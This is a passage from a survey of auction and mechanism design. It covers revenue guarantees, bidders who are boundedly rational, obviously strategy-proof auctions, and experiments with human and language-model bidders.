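Bids can't be negative, so β(w) is at least w/4. Since that applies to every lower value too, the integral is at least w²/8, and β(w) must be at least w/4 + w/16 = 5w/16. Substituting this bound back in raises it to 21w/64, and further rounds approach w/3. Revenue is therefore at least the average of v/3, which is 1/6, out of a total surplus of 1/2. Without the simplifying assumptions, the price at a particular value may be below v/3, but the bound still applies to the distribution of winning bids, so low prices can't be more common overall than if the price were always v/3.

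The patent example reaches this limit. Each company bids a third of its signal, so the winning bid is v/3. A company that bids more wins more often but pays more each time, and the two effects cancel exactly, no matter how far it raises its bid.

With N bidders, the guaranteed revenue is (N − 1)/(4N − 2), which rises towards 1/4 as N grows. Even when there are many bidders, they can therefore keep half the surplus. When bidders' values differ, the guaranteed revenue depends on the average value of the losing bidders.

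Welfare can also suffer when bidders' values differ. Suppose two bidders have independent uniform values, and each sees only the other's value. In one equilibrium, each bids half the value they see, so the item always goes to the bidder who values it less. Expected welfare is then 1/3 instead of the maximum 2/3. Bergemann and colleagues note that if bidders with independent values know at least their own, the first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of maximum welfare.

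### Why the second-price auction guarantees nothing

Suppose the informed and uninformed bidders compete in a second-price auction without a reserve. The informed bidder bids the item's value, v, and the uninformed bidder bids 0. The uninformed bidder has no reason to bid more, because outbidding the rival means paying exactly what the item is worth. The informed bidder therefore gets the item for nothing, and the seller earns nothing. These bids would not be stable in a first-price auction, because an informed bidder facing a bid of zero would bid almost nothing, and the uninformed bidder would then outbid them.

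A reserve price helps only a little. If the uninformed bidder stays out, a reserve of r acts as a posted price of r for the other bidder. Suppose that bidder has learned only whether the value exceeds 2r. If it doesn't, they expect a value of r and may refuse to buy, so the seller may earn only r(1 − 2r) on average, which is at most 1/8. The best posted price, 1/4, guarantees the same 1/8.

Bergemann and colleagues found that the first-price auction's guarantee is at least as high as that of any format that matches its revenue when values are private, independent and symmetric. But this ranking depends on lopsided equilibria like the one above. If bidders are alike, their information is affiliated and higher signals lead to higher bids, then the first-price, second-price and ascending auctions all have the same guarantee. A seller who is confident that these conditions hold has little reason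 to change format for a better guarantee.

### Auctions built to maximise the guarantee

In *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, Du (2018) looked for auctions with better guarantees. When there is a single buyer, the buyer chooses a probability z of getting the item and pays X(e^(z/A) − 1), where the seller sets A and X to suit the prior. For the uniform buyer, the best constants are about A = 0.80 and X = 0.16. The mechanism is then exactly equivalent to a random posted price between 0.204 and 0.715, with lower prices more likely. The table compares it with two fixed prices, assuming that an indifferent buyer refuses.

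| What the buyer knows | Price of 1/2 | Price of 1/4 | Random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.220 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| Whether the value exceeds 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| Whether the value exceeds 0.715 | 0.142 | 0.250 | 0.204 |

Under the random price, the average payment rises in a straight line with the buyer's estimate over most of the range. The estimates always average 1/2, so expected revenue depends little on how the buyer formed them. The lowest expected revenue, 0.204, equals what the seller earns under the buyer-optimal signal described earlier. No mechanism earns more against that signal, so no mechanism can guarantee more. If the buyer turns out to be fully informed, the random price earns 12 percent less than the best price for that case.

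With several buyers, each requests a share of the item and pays an amount that depends only on the request, not on the share received. If three buyers request 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the lowest bidder gets a third of 0.3, or 0.1. The middle bidder gets that 0.1 plus half of the 0.3 difference between the two lower requests, or 0.25. The highest bidder gets that 0.25 plus the full 0.3 difference between the two higher requests, or 0.55. Du proves that the guaranteed revenue approaches the whole surplus as the number of buyers grows, with constants that depend only on the range of possible values.

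Du's auction isn't the best one for a small number of bidders. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, in *Informationally Robust Optimal Auction Design*, had solved the case of two bidders and two possible values, and Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, solved the problem for any number of bidders. Their answer is a proportional auction, in which each bidder's chance of winning and share of the total payment are proportional to their bid. For two bidders and a uniform value, if the seller must sell and the bids add up to x, the total payment is

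½ [1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x].

If two bidders bid 1 and 3, they pay 0.377 in total. The first wins with probability 1/4 and pays 0.094, and the second wins with probability 3/4 and pays 0.283. This auction guarantees the seller revenue of 1/4. If the seller may keep the item, selling it only some of the time when the bids total less than about 1.79 raises the guarantee to 0.281.

In the worst case for this auction, the bidders' signals are independent and the value depends only on their sum. The seller then has no reason to prefer one bidder to another. As the number of bidders N grows, each bidder's signal becomes a smaller part of the total information, and their combined surplus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

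| Mechanism | Guarantee, 2 bidders | 10 bidders | Limit with many bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posted price of 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First-price, no reserve | 0.167 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| Proportional, must sell | 0.250 | 0.407 | 0.500 |
| Proportional, may keep the item | 0.281 | 0.407 | 0.500 |

All these figures assume that bidders respond optimally to everything they know. In *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, Zhang (2026) requires only that no single fixed bid would have earned a bidder more on average, a standard that simple learning algorithms meet. Suppose two bidders know whether the item is worth 0 or 1, with equal odds, and both bid 0 when it is worth 0 and 1/3 when it is worth 1. Each earns 1/6 on average. A fixed bid just above 1/3 would always win, but it would overpay half the time and earn no more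 than 1/6, so the low prices can persist. Under this weaker standard, the first-price guarantee with two bidders and uniformly distributed values drops from 0.167 to 0.047. In the worst case, both bid zero whenever the value is below 0.673. The guarantee is 0.192 with ten bidders and still approaches 1/4 as the number of bidders grows.

### Selling several goods

A seller of several goods may know the distribution of buyers' values for each good but not how those values are correlated. If there are two goods, each with a value uniform on [0, 1], selling each at 1/2 earns 1/2 in total whatever the correlation. If the values are independent, selling the two as a bundle at 0.82 earns more, about 0.54. But if every buyer who values one good below 0.82 values the other just enough to bring the total to slightly under 0.82, only 18 percent of buyers accept, and the bundle earns about 0.15. No fixed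 bundle price guarantees more than 1/4.

Gabriel Carroll proved in 2017 that selling separately gives such a seller the best guarantee of any mechanism, a result that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) discusses alongside the auction guarantees. The conclusion depends on what the seller doesn't know. *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2021) shows that a single bundle is best if the seller knows how widely the total value varies, instead of each good's value. *Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2021) shows that bundling is also best if the seller knows the distribution of values but not how the buyer learns about them.

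### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Nobody expects bidders to hold exactly the information that hurts the seller most, and Brooks and Du (2021) concede that ruling nothing out is as extreme as assuming the seller knows everything. They argue that the worst case is still instructive because a mechanism with a high guarantee must work in many settings. The information that limits the seller most also tends to be simple, since the seller can use bets to exploit complicated correlations. In *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, Brooks and Du (2024) compare the highest revenue any mechanism can guarantee with the most a seller could earn if she knew the information structure and it was the worst one for her. The two are equal in their applications to auctions, trade and public goods, as with the 0.204 for one uniform buyer.

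The main precedent for this defence is the third of Myerson's three computer runs, which was the hardest for the seller and led to the most useful theory. That is only one success, and Brooks and Du admit that they can't define simplicity in general.

Tilman Börgers objected in 2017 that a seller needn't settle for one cautious mechanism, because it could add options that let bidders reveal what kind of information they have, and so earn more in the easier cases. Brooks and Du reply that bidders would have to report beliefs about their rivals' beliefs, which no one could put into words. This reply is persuasive when the options are elaborate bets, but less so when bidders need only report a simple fact, such as whether only one of them has inspected the oil field.

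*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) compares three aims for a seller who wants to prepare for the worst and knows only that a buyer's value lies between two limits. With limits of 1 and 100, the three aims lead to very different prices.

| Seller's aim | Pricing | Revenue if the value is 1 | If it is 10 | If it is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum revenue | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
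| Highest minimum share of the optimum | Random, from 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Smallest maximum loss against the optimum | Random, from 37 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 63 |

When the scale of values is unknown, a seller who maximises minimum revenue prepares only for the buyer who values the item least. Hartline therefore prefers to maximise the guaranteed share of the optimal revenue there, but accepts minimum revenue for problems like the common-value auctions above. In those auctions the prior fixes the average value, so the worst case can't simply be that the item is worth little.

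The guarantee is therefore vulnerable to errors in the prior. Brooks and Du prove that the proportional auction's guarantee changes only slightly if the prior is slightly wrong, and that with many bidders even a badly wrong prior costs the seller almost nothing. With few bidders, a serious error can be expensive. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) assumes the seller knows less, for example only the distribution of the highest or second-highest bid in its records. The seller then maximizes worst-case revenue over the bidder distributions that could have produced those records.

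Brooks and Du know of no seller who has used a proportional auction. The nearest real example they found is the voucher auctions that privatised Soviet state assets in the 1990s. First-price auctions have a weaker guarantee, but sellers already run them. With two bidders and a uniformly distributed value, a first-price auction guarantees a third of the surplus, while a second-price auction guarantees nothing.

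## What changes when bidders misjudge their rivals or follow rules of thumb?

Nearly all the guarantees in the last section assume that bidders respond optimally to whatever they know. In laboratory auctions, many people instead misjudge their rivals, apply rules such as "bid what it's worth to me", or bid above their value where that can only hurt them. A seller can design a sale to profit from such errors or to prevent them.

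### A buyer who always bids their value

*Optimal Auctions for Partially Rational Bidders* (Wang and Tang, 2015) studies a buyer who sometimes optimises and sometimes follows a fixed rule. One of its examples is an advertiser who bids the whole budget because missing a slot with money left over would be hard to explain to a superior. The seller knows how common each behaviour is but can't tell which one a given buyer will follow.

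Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the buyer is equally likely to be rational or lazy. A lazy buyer bids their value whatever the rules are. A posted price of 1/2 earns 1/4 on average from either. Now suppose the seller asks for a bid of at least r and charges exactly what the buyer bids. A rational buyer with a value above r bids r, while a lazy one pays their full value. Expected revenue is

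½ · r(1 − r) + ½ · (1 − r²)/2 = ¼ + ½r − ¾r²,

which is highest at r = 1/3. The seller then earns 1/3, a third more than the classical benchmark.

| Sale | Revenue from a rational buyer | Revenue from a lazy buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Pay your bid, at least 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| The same with a floor of 0.35, plus a half chance for bids from 0.28 | 0.223 | 0.450 | 0.336 |
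| Seller can tell the two apart | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

In the third row, a bid of at least 0.35 always wins, a bid between 0.28 and 0.35 wins half the time, and a winner pays their bid. For a rational buyer, this is equivalent to a price equally likely to be 0.28 or 0.42, which earns a little less than a fixed price of 0.35. But lazy buyers with values between 0.28 and 0.35 now pay something, and that more than covers the loss. If the seller narrows the range of bids that win half the time, the loss shrinks with the square of the width while the gain shrinks only in proportion to the width, so adding another option with a narrow enough range always raises revenue. Wang and Tang prove that no finite menu is optimal, although for uniform values a menu of k options comes within 1/k² of the best revenue. They can't compute the exact optimum even for this example.

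The seller also loses money by using a mechanism that leads rational buyers to report their values truthfully. A rational buyer with a value of 0.8 bids 1/3 here. Under the revelation principle, the seller would ask for the value and place that low bid on the buyer's behalf. But a lazy buyer who reports 0.8 would then also pay 1/3 instead of 0.8. When rational buyers report truthfully, the seller can't charge lazy ones more, so revenue falls back to at most 1/4. Wang and Tang show that the seller would gain nothing by also asking buyers whether they are lazy.

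With several bidders, lazy ones make the first-price auction more profitable than the second-price auction. For example, suppose there are two bidders, each lazy with probability 1/2. A rational bidder who bids b, up to 1/2, wins with probability 1.5b, so the best bid is half the value, as it is against a rational rival. Lazy bidders pay their full value when they win the first-price auction. That auction earns 25/48 (0.521) with no reserve, while the second-price auction earns 5/12 (0.417) with its best reserve.

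These gains last only as long as lazy buyers keep paying everything the item is worth to them. Wang and Tang cite some evidence that buyers have habits that lose them money. Young Han Lee and Ulrike Malmendier found that in 42 percent of the auctions they studied, the final price was higher than a fixed price at which the bidders could have bought the same item.

### Bidders who think a fixed number of steps ahead

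Other bidders do optimise, but based on mistaken beliefs about their rivals. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 bidder doesn't think strategically and bids either at random or their own value. A level-1 bidder assumes that rivals are level-0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 bidder assumes they are level-1, and so on. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* covers this family of models. *Level-k Thinking in Average Bid Procurement Auctions* (2013) reports that Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri used level-k reasoning in 2007 to explain two common experimental findings, overbidding in private-value auctions and the winner's curse. Other researchers have explained overbidding by risk aversion, the joy of winning or the fear of regret.

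Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and both are level-1, meaning that each bids optimally against a rival assumed to bid either at random or truthfully. In a first-price auction without a reserve, random bids between 0 and 1 have the same distribution as truthful ones, so under either assumption each bidder bids half their value, which is also the equilibrium bid. With a reserve of r, the two assumptions lead to different bids. A bidder with value v above r who expects the rival to bid at random between r and 1 bids (v + r)/2, which is more than the equilibrium bid. A bidder who expects the rival to bid truthfully when the rival's value is at least r, and to stay out otherwise, bids the larger of v/2 and r.

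| Bidders in a first-price auction | Best reserve | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| In equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Level-1, expecting random bids | 0.447 | 0.482 |
| Level-1, expecting truthful bids | 0.577 | 0.385 |

In the second row, revenue exceeds the most any auction could earn in equilibrium. Crawford, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Behaviorally optimal auction design*, show that this happens often. They assume the seller knows how many bidders reason at each level, and find that level-k bidding also changes the best reserve. As the table shows, whether revenue and the best reserve rise or fall can depend on what level-0 bidders do. The seller can't observe that, because level-0 bidders may exist only in other bidders' beliefs.

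The seller can also bet against bidders' mistaken beliefs. A level-1 bidder who expects random bids between 0.447 and 1 thinks the rival has a 36 percent chance of bidding more than 0.8, but a level-1 rival never bids more than 0.724. The seller could charge the bidder up to 0.36 for a ticket that pays 1 if the rival bids above 0.8, and would never have to pay out against such a rival. Crawford and colleagues find that an exotic auction exploiting such beliefs can earn far more than the classical maximum.

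*Level-k Mechanism Design* (2019), by Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano, studies a designer with the more modest aim of getting a chosen outcome from bidders at every level of reasoning. The classical limits mostly apply again. Suppose a level-2 bidder with a value of 0.7 acts as a level-2 bidder with a value of 0.5 would. They expect to get the outcome the designer intended for 0.5, so the designer has to make sure they don't prefer it. This is almost the same constraint as in the standard theory. The extra revenue in the 2009 paper therefore depends on knowing how bidders reason and exploiting their errors.

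### Bidders who ignore what rivals know

Cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, models a different mistake. A cursed bidder correctly predicts how often rivals will make each bid, but ignores the link between those bids and what the rivals know. In the earlier example of two companies bidding for a patent in a second-price auction, a company that bids its own estimate of the patent's value is fully cursed.

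If both companies are fully cursed, the seller earns 0.4 on average, compared with 1/6 when both allow for the winner's curse. If both are half-cursed, each bids halfway between its estimate and its signal, and the seller earns 0.283 on average. The patent is worth 0.5 on average, so the fully cursed companies still make a combined average profit of 0.1.

### Do people bid this way?

Without a reserve, level-1 bidders in the first-price example bid as they would in equilibrium, so an ordinary auction may not show which model is right. In 2023 Itzhak Rasooly published an experiment using two auctions in which the predictions differ. One was an all-pay auction, where bidders pay their bids whether or not they win. With two bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium bid is v²/2. A level-1 bidder expects to gain vb − b from a bid of b, which is never positive, and so bids nothing. A level-2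 bidder expects this and bids only slightly more than zero.

Subjects bid much more than the level-k model predicts for plausible levels of reasoning, and equilibrium described their bids better. To fit the data, Rasooly had to assume implausibly high levels, which were unrelated to the levels the same subjects showed in a game known to trigger level-k reasoning. When asked how they had chosen their bids, subjects almost never mentioned considering what rivals would think. This is a serious problem for a seller who wants to set a reserve price for level-k bidders, even though the model predicts behaviour well in other games.

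### Overbidding when the truth is best

Neither the level-k model nor the cursed-bidder model explains why people make mistakes in second-price auctions with private values. Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that both kinds of bidders would bid truthfully in these auctions, because truthful bidding is a best response to any belief about rivals.

People often don't bid their true value in second-price auctions. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin told each subject what a prize was worth to them, then ran either sealed-bid second-price auctions or ascending auctions 30 times in a row. Truthful bidding would have produced a price equal to the second-highest value every time. This happened in 76 percent of the ascending auctions and in at most 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones, where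 prices were still far off after 30 rounds. In a 1993 second-price experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were equal to it and 6 percent were below it (results collected in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

Some of the difficulty remains even without rivals. In one procedure, subjects name the lowest price at which they would sell a card. The experimenter then draws a price at random and buys the card at that price if it meets the subject's minimum. Subjects do best by naming the card's value. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott used a card that subjects could exchange for two dollars, and five out of six named the wrong price on their first try.

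Bidders may be slow to learn not to overbid because they lose so little by it. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.7 bids 0.8 against one truthful rival whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The extra 0.1 changes the outcome only when the rival's value is between 0.7 and 0.8, and the average loss is 0.005. The seller gains much more. If both bidders bid 0.1 above their values, revenue from an auction without a reserve rises from 0.333 to 0.433, which is above the classical benchmark of 0.417. A seller who cares only about revenue may therefore prefer to leave bidders confused. Li's 2024 article cites a formal version of this argument by Jiangtao Li (a different Li) and Piotr Dworczak.

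### Why a rising price is easier than a sealed bid

Some sellers, such as governments that care about welfare, want bidders to avoid mistakes. Bidders who can see that bidding truthfully is safe also don't need to pay for strategic advice. Second-price sealed-bid and ascending auctions have the same dominant strategy, so the standard definition of a dominant strategy can't explain why people find one auction easier than the other.

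Li's 2017 paper proposes a stricter definition. A strategy is obviously dominant if, for every alternative strategy, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best, comparing outcomes from the first point where the two call for different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful behaviour is obviously dominant for every bidder.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.7 could bid 0.7 or 0.9. The worst result of bidding 0.7 is losing, which is worth 0. The best result of bidding 0.9 is winning at a price near 0, which is worth about 0.7. Truthful bidding therefore fails the test, because its worst result is worse than the best result of overbidding. To see that truthful bidding is still best, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid and notice that whenever 0.9 wins at a price below 0.7, 0.7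 also wins at that price.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they choose, and the last one left wins at the price where the auction stops. Consider a bidder who values the item at 0.7. At a price of 0.4, quitting gives 0, and staying in until 0.7 can't give less than 0. At 0.75, quitting gives 0, and staying can't give more than 0. The bidder can see what to do without comparing the two choices for each possible rival bid. With two bidders whose values are uniform, a clock that starts at 1/2 also earns the classical optimum of 5/12 in expected revenue. In theory, the seller loses no revenue by using this simpler format when bidders are identical and the prior is regular.

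Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant by knowing which outcomes might follow from each strategy, without working out how those outcomes compare case by case. He also proves that a seller can run an obviously strategy-proof mechanism by making only promises that each bidder could check. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the seller could secretly add a fake bid just below the highest one. The winner would then pay almost their full bid, so bidders who suspected this would bid less than their values. A fake rival in a clock auction might also raise the price, but bidders would still do best to stay in until the price reached their value.

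This matters most when nobody can check the seller's calculations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission sold radio spectrum for $19.8 billion in an auction that included buying back broadcast rights from television stations. To find out whether it could do without a station's rights, it had to solve a very hard problem on a network of up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints. But each station saw only a falling series of offers, and could tell without understanding the algorithm that it should stay in until the offer fell below what its rights were worth.

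Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are less useful when a seller has several different items. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) cites an earlier proof that no such mechanism always maximises welfare, even if each bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of their values for the individual items.

### Li's experiment

Li tested the definition by having groups of four students bid for money prizes. Eighteen groups used a sealed-bid second-price auction and 18 used a clock auction. Each student's value for a prize was the sum of a number between $10 and $110 shared by the whole group and a private number between $0 and $20. The groups played ten rounds, then ten more under an unfamiliar rule. Under that rule, the highest bidder won only by beating the next-highest bid by at least a random amount of up to $3, and paid the next-highest bid plus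 that amount. The table shows the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value.

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| With the random amount | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| With the random amount | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

If everyone had bid truthfully, the winner would have made about $4 on average, which is less than the early errors in the sealed-bid auction. Li also compared two ways of sharing out four prizes of different sizes. The outcome differed from that of truthful play in 36 percent of games when subjects submitted ranked lists, but in 7 percent when they took turns picking a prize, which is obviously strategy-proof. In a single round with stakes twelve times as high, the rates were 40 percent and 8 percent.

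### What does the clock add?

A clock auction differs from a sealed-bid one in several ways at once. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, describes an experiment that separated these differences. In one version, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise until those bids settled the auction. In another, they bid on a live clock without seeing when rivals dropped out. In a third, they saw rivals drop out, as in Li's design.

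Only the live clocks are obviously strategy-proof, so by that criterion the first version should do no better than an ordinary sealed bid. But it closed about half the gap in truthful bidding between the sealed-bid auction and the full clock. Making the clock live closed another 12 percent of the gap, which wasn't statistically significant. Showing rivals' exits closed almost 40 percent, although this tells a bidder nothing useful when values are private. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover dominant strategies from feedback rather than by looking for them, and that how the feedback is presented matters a great deal.

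*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) offers another explanation. Suppose bids must be in whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and a bidder's value is $3.50. The best bid is $4. To see that it beats $7, the bidder must consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6. To see that it beats $5, the bidder need only consider a rival bid of $4, because the two bids give the same result in every other case. A bidder who keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid will always end up at $4. In a clock auction, the bidder makes this kind of comparison at every price, choosing between quitting now and quitting one step later.

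This would explain why watching a clock helps even those who have already bid, and why changing only the description of the auction doesn't help. In 2023 Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas told some bidders in a second-price auction that rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid only decided whether they bought at it. These bidders bid no more truthfully than those who read the usual rules. But Zhang admits that the evidence can't separate the effect of comparing neighbouring bids from ordinary learning, since the subjects who watched the clock also saw what their last bid had done.

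Zhang also gives examples where obvious strategy-proofness is a poor guide to difficulty. Solving a Sudoku puzzle counts as obviously strategy-proof because only the right answer wins. In another example, two people each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is plainly best, but it fails the test because its worst result is 10 and the best result of picking 9 is 209.

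### How far ahead must a bidder plan?

Another weakness of obvious dominance is that it can require players to plan too far ahead. If White can force a win from some chess position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, but strong players still miss it. Li explains how Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan addressed this in 2023 by assuming that a player can foresee only some of their own later decisions. The player's plan must then be at least as good in its worst case as any alternative in its best case, and the worst case includes anything the player might do at the decisions they can't foresee.

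Li's original test assumes that the player can foresee every later decision. A clock auction passes even when bidders look only one step ahead. At a price of 0.4, a bidder with a value of 0.7 can plan to stay for one more step and then quit, which might win the item at a good price and can't lose money. The bidder makes a similar plan at each new price, and so stays in until the price reaches 0.7 without ever planning that far ahead.

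The strictest version assumes that the player can't foresee any later decision. The clock fails this test because a bidder who stays in at 0.40 might later get carried away and pay 0.95. A posted price passes because the buyer has no further decision to make after accepting or refusing it. For two informed bidders with uniform values, using sequential posted prices would cost the seller the 6 percent of revenue calculated earlier.

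### Auctions with flaws that bidders may not see

A seller might settle for making lies look unattractive rather than making truthfulness obvious. In 2020, Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed calling a mechanism "not obviously manipulable" if no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than the truth. The first-price auction fails this test because a bidder with a value of 0.7 always earns 0 by bidding truthfully but might earn 0.4 by bidding 0.3.

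*Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2024) shows how little an auction needs to pass this test. If a bidder can only win or lose, and the auction guarantees some welfare and revenue, the requirement is that for every possible value some set of rival bids lets the bidder win for free (the "golden ticket") and another makes the bidder lose (the "wooden spoon"). For example, suppose the winner of a two-bidder first-price auction pays nothing if the other bid is exactly 0. The best case for a truthful bidder is then winning for free, which no lie can improve on, and the worst case is a payoff of 0. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the free win essentially never happens. If bidders were truthful, the seller would collect the higher bidder's full value, which is 2/3 on average.

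When an auction can have several winners, Archbold and colleagues give the lowest winning bidder the item for free and charge the other winners their bids. If the seller can find the best allocation and there can be ten winners, this earns at least 90 percent of the optimal revenue for any set of bids.

These figures depend entirely on bidders telling the truth in what is nearly a pay-your-bid auction, where a truthful winner almost never makes a profit. Troyan and Morrill took their evidence from school choice and similar matching systems, in which many people take part only once. In auctions, people do notice the incentive to bid less than their value. Laboratory bidders in first-price auctions bid below their values, though by less than equilibrium requires.

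### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues recently tested five language models in seven auction formats. They told each bidder its value, or a signal of it, and instructed it to maximise expected profit. They then compared the bids with human results they reconstructed from published summaries. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures for common-value auctions come from data on profits and are rougher.

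| Format | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Second-price, related private values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| Second-price, independent private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| Ascending clock, related private values | 3.5 | 0.8 | No usable bids |

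GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, three models without extended reasoning, had trouble with roughly the same auction formats as people do, but their errors often went in the opposite direction. In second-price auctions with independent private values, 81 percent of GPT-4o's errors were bids below its value, whereas people mostly bid too much. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, made almost no errors with private values. In the clock auctions it stated the dominant strategy outright instead of going through the price steps. Shah and colleagues conclude that simulated bidders can help a designer guess which of two formats people will find harder, but not how large people's errors will be or in which direction.

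In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) study how to help language models bid closer to their true values. Three bidders had values between $0 and $49. Switching from sealed bids to a clock auction that didn't show when rivals dropped out cut the average underbid from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma 3 27B and from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were closer to begin with and improved less. The experiment used older models that still make such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues note that more capable models already bid almost truthfully, so they have little to gain.

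Prompts also made a difference. Laying out the possible payoffs case by case roughly halved the models' errors, in auctions and in a school-matching task. Prompts to plan ahead or to think about what rivals believed made play worse overall. In the auctions, the prompts that improved the bids didn't bring a matching improvement in the models' explanations of their strategy.

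## How much of the optimal revenue survives when buyers are only nearly optimal?

The bidders in the last section made errors that followed a pattern, so a seller who knew the pattern could plan for it. Other buyers understand the offer well enough but don't bother about small differences. Suppose a buyer may take any option that leaves them less than ε short of their best one, and the seller can't predict which. (Menus too long to search are a separate problem.)

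A posted price loses little revenue when buyers are only nearly optimal, because only buyers with values close to the price might choose differently from exact optimizers. If a buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer is sure to buy only when the surplus is at least ε, a price of p earns p(1 − p − ε) in the worst case. The best price is then (1 − ε)/2, which earns (1 − ε)²/4. With ε = 0.05 that is 0.226, compared with 0.25 from a buyer who optimizes exactly, and keeping the price at 1/2 would still earn 0.225. If the buyer instead always erred in the seller's favor, accepting prices up to 0.05 above their value, the seller could charge 0.525 and earn 0.276.

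### A tie that a third of the buyers face

Menus of qualities are more fragile. Suppose two-thirds of buyers value quality at 1 per unit and the rest value it at 2, while quality q costs the seller q²/2. If buyers optimize exactly, the most profitable menu offers quality 0.5 at a price of 0.5 and quality 2 at 3.5. The seller earns 0.375 on each low-quality sale and 1.5 on each high-quality sale, an average of 0.75 per buyer.

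A keen buyer gets a surplus of 0.5 from either version. The seller set the prices this way because charging less than 3.5 for the better version would have reduced profit. But if keen buyers choose the cheap version, profit halves to 0.375, however small ε is. The other buyers are indifferent between the cheap version and nothing. If, in addition, they buy nothing, profit falls to 0.125.

Small price cuts break the ties in the seller's favour. The last column below shows the lowest profit the seller could earn when ε is 0.05.

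| Price of quality 0.5 | Price of quality 2 | Profit from exact buyers | Lowest profit, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 3.45 | 0.733 | 0.483 |
| 0.45 | 3.40 | 0.683 | 0.683 |

Cutting only the better version's price by 0.05 wins back the keen buyers and costs about 0.017. Winning back the other buyers as well costs more, because a cheaper basic version also attracts keen buyers, so the better version's price must fall by 0.10.

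Recent designs still rely on such ties. In *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026), the seller has a signal that is either the buyer's exact value or pure noise. The seller hides a default price, the buyer guesses the signal, and a correct guess lowers the price to the signal. If the signal is accurate, a buyer who guesses their own value pays that value and gets no surplus. With a uniform value, the seller collects 0.5 on average if such buyers buy and nothing if they don't. A further discount of 0.05 after a correct guess would secure the sale from any buyer with ε = 0.05 and a value above 0.05, and the seller would collect about 0.45 on average. The discount would cost the seller nothing when the signal is noise, because the buyer then has no chance of guessing it.

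### Finer menus lose more

The two-version menu has one obvious weak point, while a long menu has many small ones. In the earlier example, a seller offers a continuous range of qualities, and buyers' value per unit of quality, v, is uniform between 0 and 1. If buyers choose optimally, the best menu sells quality 2v − 1 at a price of v² − 1/4. A buyer who takes the option meant for someone whose value is lower by d loses only d². With ε = 0.01, buyers may therefore choose an option meant for someone whose value is almost 0.1 lower, which reduces the quality they buy by almost 0.2. The table compares this menu with one that offers a single quality of 2/3 at a price of 4/9, again assuming that buyers make the nearly optimal choices that are worst for the seller.

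| ε | Full range of qualities | One quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.057 |

The seller's loss on the full menu grows roughly with the square root of ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. On these numbers, a seller who suspects that buyers are even mildly careless should drop the fine distinctions from the menu.

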